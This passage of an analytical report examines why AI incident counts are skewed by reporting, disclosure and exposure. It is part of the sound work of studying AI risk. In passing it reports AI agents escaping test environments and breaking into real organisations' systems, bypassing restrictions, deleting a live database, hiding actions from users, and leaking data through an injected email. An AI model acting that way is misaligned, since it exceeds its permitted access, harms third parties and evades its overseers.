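Journalistic habits can also affect whether an event looks like a harm. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% elsewhere. North American articles on other subjects were also more often negative (41%, compared with 15–25% elsewhere).

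If databases drew only on negative articles, North America would supply more than twice as many candidates per AI article as the other regions. The comparison with other subjects suggests that much of this gap arises because the North American press is more negative in general. That comparison is limited because the "other" articles all came from a search for "AI" and coverage by 12 English-language organisations may not resemble what most people in China or the Middle East read.

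AIM could support a correction similar to target-group background, the method that compares records of one species with records of others. Its software processes about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, of which roughly 10 to 30 become entries. Dividing each country's entries by all its AI news events would remove the effect of any reporting effort that applies equally to good and bad news. Piper and Pearman's results suggest that effort often differs between the two. The division would also make a country with many product launches look safer, because launches add to its total of AI news events.

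### A comparison with landslides

Researchers have an independent world map of landslides, but nobody has one of AI failures. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) used the landslide map to study 54,806 articles about foreign landslides in German newspapers from 2000 to 2024. They grouped each country's articles into "news events", starting a new one after five days without coverage, a rule much like AIM's. They compared the 4,567 news events with EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and with a World Bank model that predicts how often landslides occur.

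| Continent | German news events | EM-DAT | World Bank model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 35.9% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Asia | 31.8% | 53.1% | 57.5% |
| Africa | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Europe had about eight times as many German news events per landslide as Asia, whichever reference was used. Italy, Switzerland and Austria each had more than China or India.

Part of the gap arises because EM-DAT mostly leaves out small landslides, while a German newspaper may well report a blocked road in Austria. But the World Bank model, which should include landslides of every size, gives nearly the same ratio. Africa seems under-reported compared with one reference and over-reported compared with the other, so even independent data can leave a region's reporting rate uncertain.

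The factor of eight comes from German newspapers' coverage of landslides, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for AI. English-language newspapers also cover some countries more than others, in their own pattern, and AIM may depend heavily on them. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the articles its news supplier processes are in English.

### Variables for a regional model

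A Poisson model of AI incidents by country would need covariates for exposure, event rate and reporting. Obvious candidates are the number of internet users, AI adoption, the size of the English-language press and press freedom.

| Variable | What it would stand for | Effect on events | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | People whom online AI systems can reach | More users and more targets for scams | More victims who can publicise what happened |
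| AI adoption | Exposure | More use, though experienced users may avoid some failures | More people who recognise AI's role, but perhaps less interest in routine failures |
| English-language press | The chance that a database finds the story | Possible, if safeguards work better in English or scammers prefer it | Higher |
| Press freedom | The chance that journalists can publish the story | Possible, if governments that restrict the press also misuse AI more | Higher |

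All four could affect both events and reporting, which makes them shared covariates. The English-language press comes closest to a pure bias covariate because it probably has little direct effect on events. But it is common in rich countries that adopted AI early, so it would be correlated with exposure.

Press freedom could be especially misleading because it may reduce the number of incidents while making each one more likely to be reported. Suppose a country with a restricted press has twice as many harmful uses of facial recognition as a freer country, but each is half as likely to be reported. The expected number of reports is then the same in both countries, and the model would estimate that press freedom has no effect. Incidents can also enter a database through foreign journalists' coverage, as China's third place in AIAAIC shows.

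Measures of public attention have similar problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a topic, to separate changes in risk from bursts of reporting. People may search for a chatbot because they read about a scandal or because they want to use it, so search data also partly measure exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that attention to AI can rise with its use, which makes incidents appear to follow use more closely than they do. The same problem could arise between countries if those that use AI most also write about it most.

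### How much of the concentration could be real

Some of the regional difference in incident counts almost certainly reflects a real difference in how many incidents occur. Countries that use more AI have more opportunities for it to fail, and the United States adopted many systems early. Cruise, for example, ran its robotaxis almost entirely in American cities, so its 12 AIID incidents would probably be American even if journalists watched every country equally closely. The automotive sector also accounts for 86 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC.

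The landslide study also offers some evidence that news counts can partly track where events happen, even when they distort the picture. German coverage was roughly in line with expectations based on EM-DAT for 85% of countries in the Global South and 53% in the Global North, although the study defined "in line" fairly generously.

It is difficult to work out how much of the concentration of AI incidents to attribute to each cause, because different combinations of exposure and reporting probability predict the same counts. The United States has 20 times as many AIAAIC incidents as India. If the two countries had the same event rate and the United States had five times India's exposure, its reporting probability would need to be four times India's. But India has more than twice as many internet users as the United States. If exposure were proportional to internet users and India's were exactly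 twice as large, the American reporting probability would need to be 40 times India's at the same event rate.

The number of internet users is probably a poor measure of exposure to robotaxis, automated hiring or police facial recognition, so the second calculation may understate American exposure. Some of the 905 incidents also date from before chatbots became common, when differences in AI use between countries may have been larger. A reporting gap as large as the one in German landslide coverage would reduce the American lead over India from 20 to 2.5, but nobody has measured that gap for AI incidents.

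To separate the two causes, researchers would need a count that does not depend on news coverage, at least in a few countries. They could ask random samples of people in the United States and India whether an AI system had harmed them, then check how many of those events were in a database. Such surveys would still miss harms that people never noticed.

### Countries with no entries

Many countries have few or no entries, so a map of incident counts may make them look safe. However, a Poisson count can easily be zero when the expected number of reports is small. If a country had 200 harmful events a year and each had a 0.5% chance of being reported, the expected count would be one report a year, and about 37% of years would have none.

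If a country has no reported incidents, 3 is a reasonable upper limit on its expected number of reports, because the chance of seeing none would be below 5% if that number were higher. The corresponding limit on events is 3 divided by the reporting probability, which is 30 events if people report 10% of them and 30,000 if they report 0.01%. If no contributor or news service covers the country, a count of zero sets no limit on events.

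German newspapers had no landslide articles for 92 of 244 countries and territories. Some of these are probably small, flat places where landslides are rare. But Tajikistan, whose landslides appear in EM-DAT, was among the countries with the least German coverage relative to its records. Counting only newspaper articles would make the country look much safer than it is.

A zero-inflated model is meant to separate countries the database does not cover from covered countries with no recorded incidents. It gives each country a probability of not being covered, estimated from the excess of zeros over what a Poisson model predicts. Unmeasured differences in event rates can produce the same excess, so separating the two would still require outside information about where people were looking for incidents.

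Changes in counts over time can also reflect changes in reporting effort. The AIID received fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. Similarly, a country's count could fall to zero if its only regular contributor stopped submitting articles.

Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower limit on harm. For a country with no entries, that limit is zero, which adds nothing to what was already known. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. A map should therefore show many countries without entries as "unknown" instead of using the colour for zero.

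## AI incident counts by developer

Recorded AI incidents cluster around a few companies as well as a few countries. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger and colleagues merged entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. To study whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred, they kept the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the event. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of these, and 140 other companies for the rest.

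The 76% applies only to companies that file with the SEC. Another 6,771 incidents involve no such company, so the five account for only about a sixth of the full collection. OpenAI, a private company outside the sample, has more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next-highest totals among companies outside the sample.

Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in securities filings, with 27 in filings about current events and six in annual or quarterly reports. Companies therefore rarely tell investors about particular incidents. An announcement on a company's website would not count, so the figure does not measure how many database entries began with a company's own announcement.

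### Provider, deployer or supplier of the model

Several companies can be involved in one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, which distinguishes the provider (roughly, the organisation that offers an AI system under its own name) from the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A third company may supply the underlying model.

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a loan. A software firm built the chatbot on one of OpenAI's models. The bank is the deployer, the software firm is the provider and OpenAI is the supplier. An analyst who counts by deployer would assign the incident only to the bank. One who counts every company involved would assign it to all three, so the companies' totals would add up to more than the number of incidents.

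When Allmendinger and colleagues give results by company, they assign each incident to its deployer, or to its provider if they can't identify a deployer. Multiple deployers split an incident equally. This rule tends to lower the totals of companies that sell AI to other businesses. It tends to raise the totals of companies that sell to the public, because a private person does not count as a deployer under the Act. If a Tesla crashes while its private owner is using the driver-assistance software, the incident goes to Tesla, but if a taxi company owns the car, the incident could go to the taxi company.

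The main analysis leaves out suppliers of underlying models. Including them added 53 incidents, an increase of about 3%, mostly through Alphabet (11), Meta (10), Amazon (7) and NVIDIA (6). The effect could be much larger for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models run inside many other companies' products, but this check covered only SEC-registered companies. The check also depends on the record or the news story naming the supplier.

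Labels for deployers are also less reliable than labels for providers. The researchers had two language models independently label a sample of incidents and repeated this three times. Agreement between the models was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AIID has the same difficulty, and Richards and colleagues list its fields as "alleged developer" and "alleged deployer". In one case, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers, while Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta.

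Of the 3,828 incidents that involve malicious use, such as scams and deepfakes, 1,706 have no named provider or deployer, so they can't be assigned to a company. Deepfakes are often hard to trace to a developer, so the totals for makers of popular image generators may be too low.

Company totals can also combine very different products. Alphabet's incidents include its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die and changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Tesla's include crashes, and no single measure of use would suit chatbots, search engines and cars.

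### Users and witnesses

A company with more users will probably have more failures and more people who could report them, but none of the studies of developers discussed here measures how incident totals grow with the number of users. That growth also depends on how editors count repeated failures.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 unrelated flaws, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance each year of encountering and publicising any given flaw. With 1 million users, the public would learn of about 63 of the flaws in a year. With 100 million users, it would learn of all 100. If editors treat all reports of the same flaw as one incident, the total rises by only 58%, and incidents per user fall by a factor of 63, although the chatbot is the same. If editors treat each user's case as a separate incident, the expected total rises from 100 to 10,000, and incidents per user stay constant.

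A developer's incident count also depends on what kind of people use its products. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or hidden what it was doing. They chose X partly because many people there use AI in their work. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from five months. A coding tool popular with programmers who post on X would probably appear in such a collection more often than an equally faulty tool for accountants.

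Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. The researchers argue from this that incidents grew faster than discussion of the subject. But the number of people using AI agents may also have grown quickly, and without usage figures the increase could reflect more use, worse behaviour or both.

### Press attention

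A famous company's failures make better news stories, so journalists are probably more likely to cover them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly expect databases built on news to favour stories that are new, emotional or about a death, and they report that incidents like those they study are under-represented in the AIID. Their report is evidence that the news misses certain kinds of failure, but it does not measure the effect of a company's name.

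Researchers could measure that effect by looking at flaws that several companies' products share. One incident in Allmendinger and colleagues' collection comes from a study of Microsoft's service and Face++, which both estimate emotions from photographs. Both rated Black basketball players as having more negative emotions than white players. If ten times as many articles about the study named Microsoft as named Face++, fame would be a likely reason, because the same researcher published both results at the same time. A single case would be weak evidence, but a few dozen would give a rough estimate of how much a famous name adds to coverage.

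Attention to one incident can also lead to reports of others. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Both developers' counts therefore rose within days of each other, partly because of a single event. A Poisson model that treats the counts as independent would not account for this.

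### Who publishes

The effect of disclosure practice is easier to see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers cases in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of its 44 incidents, 24 come from public documents. Of these, 21 come from system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post.

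Ranking developers by these 24 incidents would put Anthropic first, with seven times as many as the next developer, and show none for Google or Meta. METR included every public incident that had enough detail, so a company could stay out of this part of the catalogue by publishing less or describing incidents only in general terms. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not report or catch.

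Outside researchers can have a similar influence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents from 17 types of source and merged duplicates to get 487 records. It recorded whether each event had harmed a real party. For example, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed, so that record counts only as a demonstration.

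The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, but the percentage depends heavily on who published the reports:

| Records included | Total | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publishers | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest publisher | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest publishers | 166 | 67 | 40% |

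The largest publisher, an independent security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of them involved realised harm. If its researchers had worked on something else, a larger share of the registry's records would involve realised harm, and AI agents would appear more harmful. None of the three percentages is a corrected estimate, because nobody knows what a representative set of publishers would look like.

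The same dependence could distort a comparison of companies in two directions. If a security researcher spends a month testing one company's assistant and publishes 20 weaknesses, that company gains up to 20 records. It then looks worse by number of records but better by the share of its records that involve actual harm.

Kumar and colleagues show how large such a distortion can be by comparing systems according to how independently they acted. Realised harm appears in 8% of records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. But researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws, which rarely involve actual harm, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and only 26 of the 59 records on autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, which cover real attacks and accidents, 6 of 7 on assistants and 30 of 33 on autonomous systems involved harm. Seven records are too few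 for a precise comparison, but most of the original gap comes from how the events became public.

Kumar and colleagues reject using their registry to rank vendors or estimate their risk. The registry has no figures for how many agents each vendor has in use or how often they run. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. One record can cover a single victim or a campaign with thousands. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest could affect what they collect.

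### Looking harder

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how a search can change a developer's incident count. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during what was meant to be a simulated exercise. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. Without the review, these incidents might never have become public.

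The first search missed some of the relevant records. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic's public total for this kind of incident rose from zero to three on 30 July and to four on 9 September, although all the events had happened by the end of July. The total of four excludes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of a Claude model.

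The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first, but the total stayed at four. More searching may therefore soon stop raising the count of serious break-ins. This conclusion depends on Anthropic's software, which selected 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access and then used Claude to review them. The software found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance.

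A developer can add many cases to its count by publishing less serious ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it plans to publish such reports more often. If it does, its count could rise even if its models improve, while a competitor that keeps similar cases private would have no entries for them.

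### One entry or thousands

Once a company has disclosed something, databases and analysts still have to decide how many incidents it contains. The four break-ins could produce any of these totals:

| What an analyst counts | Total |
|---|---|
| AIM entry for the three break-ins announced in July | 1 |
| Incidents, by Anthropic's definition | 4 |
| Test runs in which Claude attacked a real target | 7 |
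| Outside systems that ran Claude's malicious software in one of the incidents | 15 |

Four of the seven runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic treats them as one incident. The AIM entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), combines break-ins at three organisations between April and July and is dated 1 September. AIM has a four-day limit on adding articles, so the announcements in July and September could also have led to separate entries.

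The October report is even harder to count. Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories, does not name the organisations involved and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An editor could create one entry for the report, four for the categories or one for each affected website. Some of the cases might have had too little impact to qualify for the AIID.

The possible totals can be far apart. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It combines the companies, so it cannot be used to compare them. It also mixes internal tests with real-world use, and successful attempts to get around safeguards with failed ones. Most of the incidents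 were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

A news-based database might record this article as a single entry. If its editors instead received the companies' files and accepted every case, even 20,000 new entries would be more than twice the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled from three databases. The developers that shared their files would then dominate any ranking by incident count.

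Totals from internal testing also depend on how much a company tests. Mills notes that developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can amount to thousands of incidents. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments designed so that it could not finish the task without escaping. If Anthropic had run twice as many of these experiments, it would have recorded about twice as many attempts by the same model. The percentage is more useful than the total, but it applies only to that artificial situation.

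### When a high count means worse systems

Even if reporting effort could explain a developer's high incident count, its systems may still be worse. Anthropic simulated one of its break-ins and tested several models on it. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All the models faced the same situation and Anthropic recorded every run, so press attention and disclosure policy cannot explain the gap. Models from different developers could differ by at least as much.

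The number of incidents a company discloses may also partly reflect how badly its models behave, since a company that finds more problems has more to publish. Of the 21 incidents that METR took from Anthropic's system cards, 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview and only one involved Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published all of them, so a general policy of openness explains this difference less convincingly than it explains the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos Preview may have behaved worse, but Anthropic may also have tested it more thoroughly or described its failures in more detail.

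Looking at who discovered each incident can help show whether a developer has a higher count because its systems are worse or because it is more open about failures. If its systems are worse, it should also have more incidents revealed by victims, customers or courts. If its lead disappears once an analyst removes the cases it disclosed itself, openness is the more likely explanation. This comparison works best between companies of similar size and fame, because both affect how many incidents outsiders find and report.

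A company can easily keep an AI system's failed escape attempt private, but a death or a large theft is more likely to become public whoever made the system. If a developer has the highest count because more of its incidents are reported, its lead should therefore shrink among the most serious incidents. These are rare, however, and someone still has to recognise that AI played a part.

A sudden change in a company's reporting policy or models can also help separate the effects of the two. If a company starts publishing minor incidents in October but keeps the same models in use, a jump in its count that month mostly reflects the new policy. A change in incidents per run is better evidence about the models when the company replaces a model but keeps its monitoring and publication rules the same.

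The most direct evidence would come from an outside investigator who searched several developers' records the same way, applied the same severity threshold and divided the number of incidents by comparable runs. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to records and staff, but the investigation covers only that company's incidents. Without similar access to other developers, the closest substitutes are mandatory crash reports and tests that give every model the same task.

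## Adjusting AI incident counts for exposure and reporting

An analyst who cannot search developers' internal records can still divide public incident counts by an estimate of use, and then ask how uneven reporting would have to be to change the answer. Take two hypothetical developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Events per million users | 10 | 20 |
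| Events | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reporting probability | 4% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 20 |
| Reports per million users | 0.4 | 2 |

B's event rate is twice A's, but A has twice as many reports as B, while B has five times as many reports per user as A. Dividing by users puts the developers in the right order but exaggerates the gap, because a failure at B is 2.5 times as likely to end up in the data as one at A.

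### How uneven reporting would have to be

The analyst sees only the users and the reports. If r is the event rate and s the reporting probability, the ratio of reports per user is

(r_B × s_B) / (r_A × s_A) = 5

Rearranging gives the ratio of event rates:

r_B / r_A = 5 / (s_B / s_A)

With the true reporting ratio of 2.5, B's event rate per user is twice A's. B's rate would be lower than A's only if B's reporting probability were more than five times A's. For any two developers, the one with more reports per user has the lower event rate only if the ratio of its reporting probability to the other's exceeds the ratio of their reports per user.

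An analyst can use this rule without knowing either reporting probability. If B's reporting probability is between half and four times A's, B's event rate is between 1.25 and 10 times A's, so B's rate is higher throughout that range. Knowing the direction of the bias also helps. If journalists watch A more closely because it is famous, s_B / s_A is probably below one, in which case the true ratio of event rates is above five.

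A fivefold difference in reporting is quite possible, though. To produce it, B would need pass rates only about 31% higher at each of the six filters described earlier. German newspapers covered European landslides about eight times as readily as Asian ones. A fiftyfold difference in reports per user would be much harder to attribute to reporting alone.

Errors in exposure lower the threshold. If B's users average three times as many conversations as A's, the ratio of reports per conversation is only about 1.7, and a reporting ratio above that is enough to reverse the ranking. Chance also makes the ratio of five uncertain. With 40 and 20 independent reports, its 95% interval is about 2.9 to 8.6. If the reports came in waves of five, the interval would be about 1.5 to 17.

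### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They begin by asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. They call this question format SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe) and modelled it on one that doctors use for clinical questions.

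The right measure of exposure depends on the question. An analyst of deepfake scams could count losses per US resident or per attempted scam. The number of residents hardly changes from year to year, but the number of attempts may multiply, so losses could rise per resident while falling per attempt.

For each estimate, the analyst first looks for an authoritative source that contains the number directly. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are inadequate too, asks experts for a plausible range. The two trends then place the question in one of four categories:

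| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the question cannot be classified. The categories do not indicate the amount of harm, so a "mitigating" problem can still be large and growing.

### Self-harm conversations with chatbots

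The main case study concerns conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025. No single source had the answer, so they combined five figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025.
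2. About 18% of them were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%, which gives a way to scale its users up to all chatbots.
4. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
5. Roughly 60% of ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

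The first four figures give the exposure, about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Multiplying by the share of undesirable replies gives the harm, about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure grew about threefold and harm about 1.7-fold, so the researchers classify the trend as mitigating. The number of matching AIID entries rose from two to 12, which alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting much worse.

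The harm estimate is exposure times OpenAI's share of undesirable replies, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share, averaged over the year. That average was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The user figures affect the result only by giving the later months of 2025 more weight. With equal use in every month, the 2025 figure would have been 40%. The calculation helps estimate the scale of the problem, but it adds no independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

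OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company measured replies in conversations it described as challenging, so replies in ordinary ones may have been better. It published no figures for models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. Some models behave worse as a conversation gets longer, and many of the best-known deaths followed thousands of messages.

Mengesha and colleagues then applied OpenAI's rates to every other company. The overall trend depends little on this assumption. If other companies had 35% of the conversations in 2025 and their share of undesirable replies stayed at 60% all year, the overall share would be about 42% instead of 33%, still well below 60%. But the method can't be used to compare developers, because it assumes they all have the same rates. It could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers on companion apps, which have fewer users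 than ChatGPT but are designed to be especially engaging.

Annual totals do not show a large change within 2025. By the researchers' figures, chatbots gave undesirable replies to about 31,000 US users a week in January 2024. The number reached roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, assuming use grew steadily over the year, and was 29,000 in December. Harm was therefore about 1.7 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, even though the weekly number ended 2025 slightly below its January 2024 level. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

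To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many possible values. This gave weights of 58.6% on mitigating, 31.6% on unclassifiable and 9.8% on escalating.

With these error factors, the rate of harm clearly falls in about 82% of simulations and clearly rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, and divides it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to those two shares. The 58.6% is the part assigned to mitigating, not the probability that the rate fell. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although both depend on the same user figures. If those figures are 30% too high, both estimates are 30% too high and the rate does not change. The most important uncertainty is in OpenAI's share of undesirable replies,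 and the error factors are only rough judgements.

### When a stable bias cancels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. The algebra is right, and their case on deepfake investment scams illustrates it. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. Dividing both counts by 4.8% gives about 1 million and 1.5 million victims, the same 1.5-fold growth as in the complaints.

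But suppose the proportion of victims who complain had risen from 4% to 6%. There would then have been about 1.2 million victims in both years, and the whole increase would be due to reporting. The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, so they cannot rule this out. The AI-related part of the fraud is even harder to track because the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. It linked about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to AI, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. The researchers left the trend unclassified.

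Their case on cyberattacks against large financial companies shows how quickly a reporting system can change. Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes an annual report on data breaches, using cases from police, insurers and security firms. It recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies one year and 50 the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The contributors change every year and the size of most victims is unknown, so the apparent fall may have little to do with the number of attacks. The researchers gave no classification for this case either.

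The chatbot case is a rough test of whether reporting to the AIID is stable. Matching entries rose sixfold while estimated harm rose 1.7-fold, so entries per estimated harm rose about 3.6-fold. An analyst who assumed stable reporting and divided entries by exposure would have concluded that the rate of harm had doubled, whereas the researchers estimated that it fell by almost half. Two entries in 2024 are too few to measure the change in reporting precisely, and most of the individual cases were suicides or self-harm, while the harm estimate counts undesirable replies. Still, the example does not support treating the reporting probability as constant.

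Exposure can also be impossible to measure. For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, the researchers had survey data on police use only up to 2020, when 54 of 268 US cities used the technology. They extrapolated that the share of jurisdictions using it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. An analyst could therefore find that exposure barely changed or that it doubled, depending on whether they counted jurisdictions or searches.

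### An index of incidents and use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues compare the growth of incidents and use across generative AI as a whole. Their incident index averages four series, each relative to its 2023 level where data exist:

- AIID incidents that involve generative AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and child-abuse reports
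- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-abuse reports
- lawsuits about generative AI, of which they found 173 filed from 2023 to 2025

The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. It counts spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. Removing one series at a time gave figures from 11.2% to 30.9%. Removing two still left a decline in every case but one, which relied on company figures with little data for 2023.

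By the sensitivity rule, if the true rate had stayed constant, the reporting probability would have had to fall about fivefold in two years to produce the whole decline, or about threefold in the variant with the smallest decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing because journalists lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine, and that this effect outweighs the extra reports that public attention brings. If they are right, reduced reporting explains part of the decline. A fivefold fall in reporting seems unlikely for lawsuits, but nobody has measured the change for news.

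Company figures have a different bias, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations even if users behave no differently. The figures also include harms the company prevented, such as a scam it stopped by banning the account. Trout and colleagues argue that these cases inflate the incident index, so the true decline is larger than the index shows. That follows only if prevented harms make up a growing share of the figures, because the index measures growth relative to the starting year and a constant share cancels out.

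The size of the decline also depends on the measure of use. AIID incidents roughly doubled while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only about sixfold over a similar period, which would leave incidents per user at about a third of their earlier level. Models process more data even when people's requests stay the same, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

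Only one of the comparisons uses incident and usage figures from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The combined index implies a much larger average fall, about 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI could have hidden a larger improvement, but the difference between the two estimates is a reason to trust the direction of the index more than the size of the fall it implies.

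### Overlap between two databases

Ecologists often use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have missed. They catch animals on two occasions and compare how much the two lists overlap. The method at first seems to suit AI incidents because several databases cover them.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 in total. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents and m in both, the estimate is

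N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two databases together have 440 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 560.

The calculation assumes that being in one database does not change an incident's chance of being in the other. AI incident databases rarely meet this condition because they rely on many of the same newspapers. Suppose the databases still had 300 and 200 incidents, but shared sources raised the overlap from 60 to 120. The estimate would fall to 500, half the true total.

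Unequal newsworthiness causes the same error even if the databases don't draw on each other. In a hypothetical case, developers A and B each have 1,000 incidents. Half of A's incidents are newsworthy because A is famous, compared with a tenth of B's. Each database independently picks up 80% of newsworthy incidents and 5% of the others.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
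| Expected incidents in each database | 425 | 125 |
| Expected incidents in both | 321 | 66 |
| Capture-recapture estimate | 562 | 236 |

Each database makes A look 3.4 times as bad as B. Capture-recapture reduces the ratio to 2.4, although the true ratio is 1. The method also underestimates both totals, because newsworthy incidents dominate the overlap and make the databases look more complete than they are. Incidents with no chance of publicity, such as a credit-scoring error that no one notices, do not affect the estimate.

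Missed matches have the opposite effect on the estimate. If an analyst fails to match 15 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333. AIM adds to this problem because it can split one event into several entries, and because its hazards have no counterpart in a database that covers only harm and near harm.

For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the work needed to match the databases. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or the web address of an article. They then grouped other records with similar text and dates up to 45 days apart, and used a language model to judge which described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it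 would tend to make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

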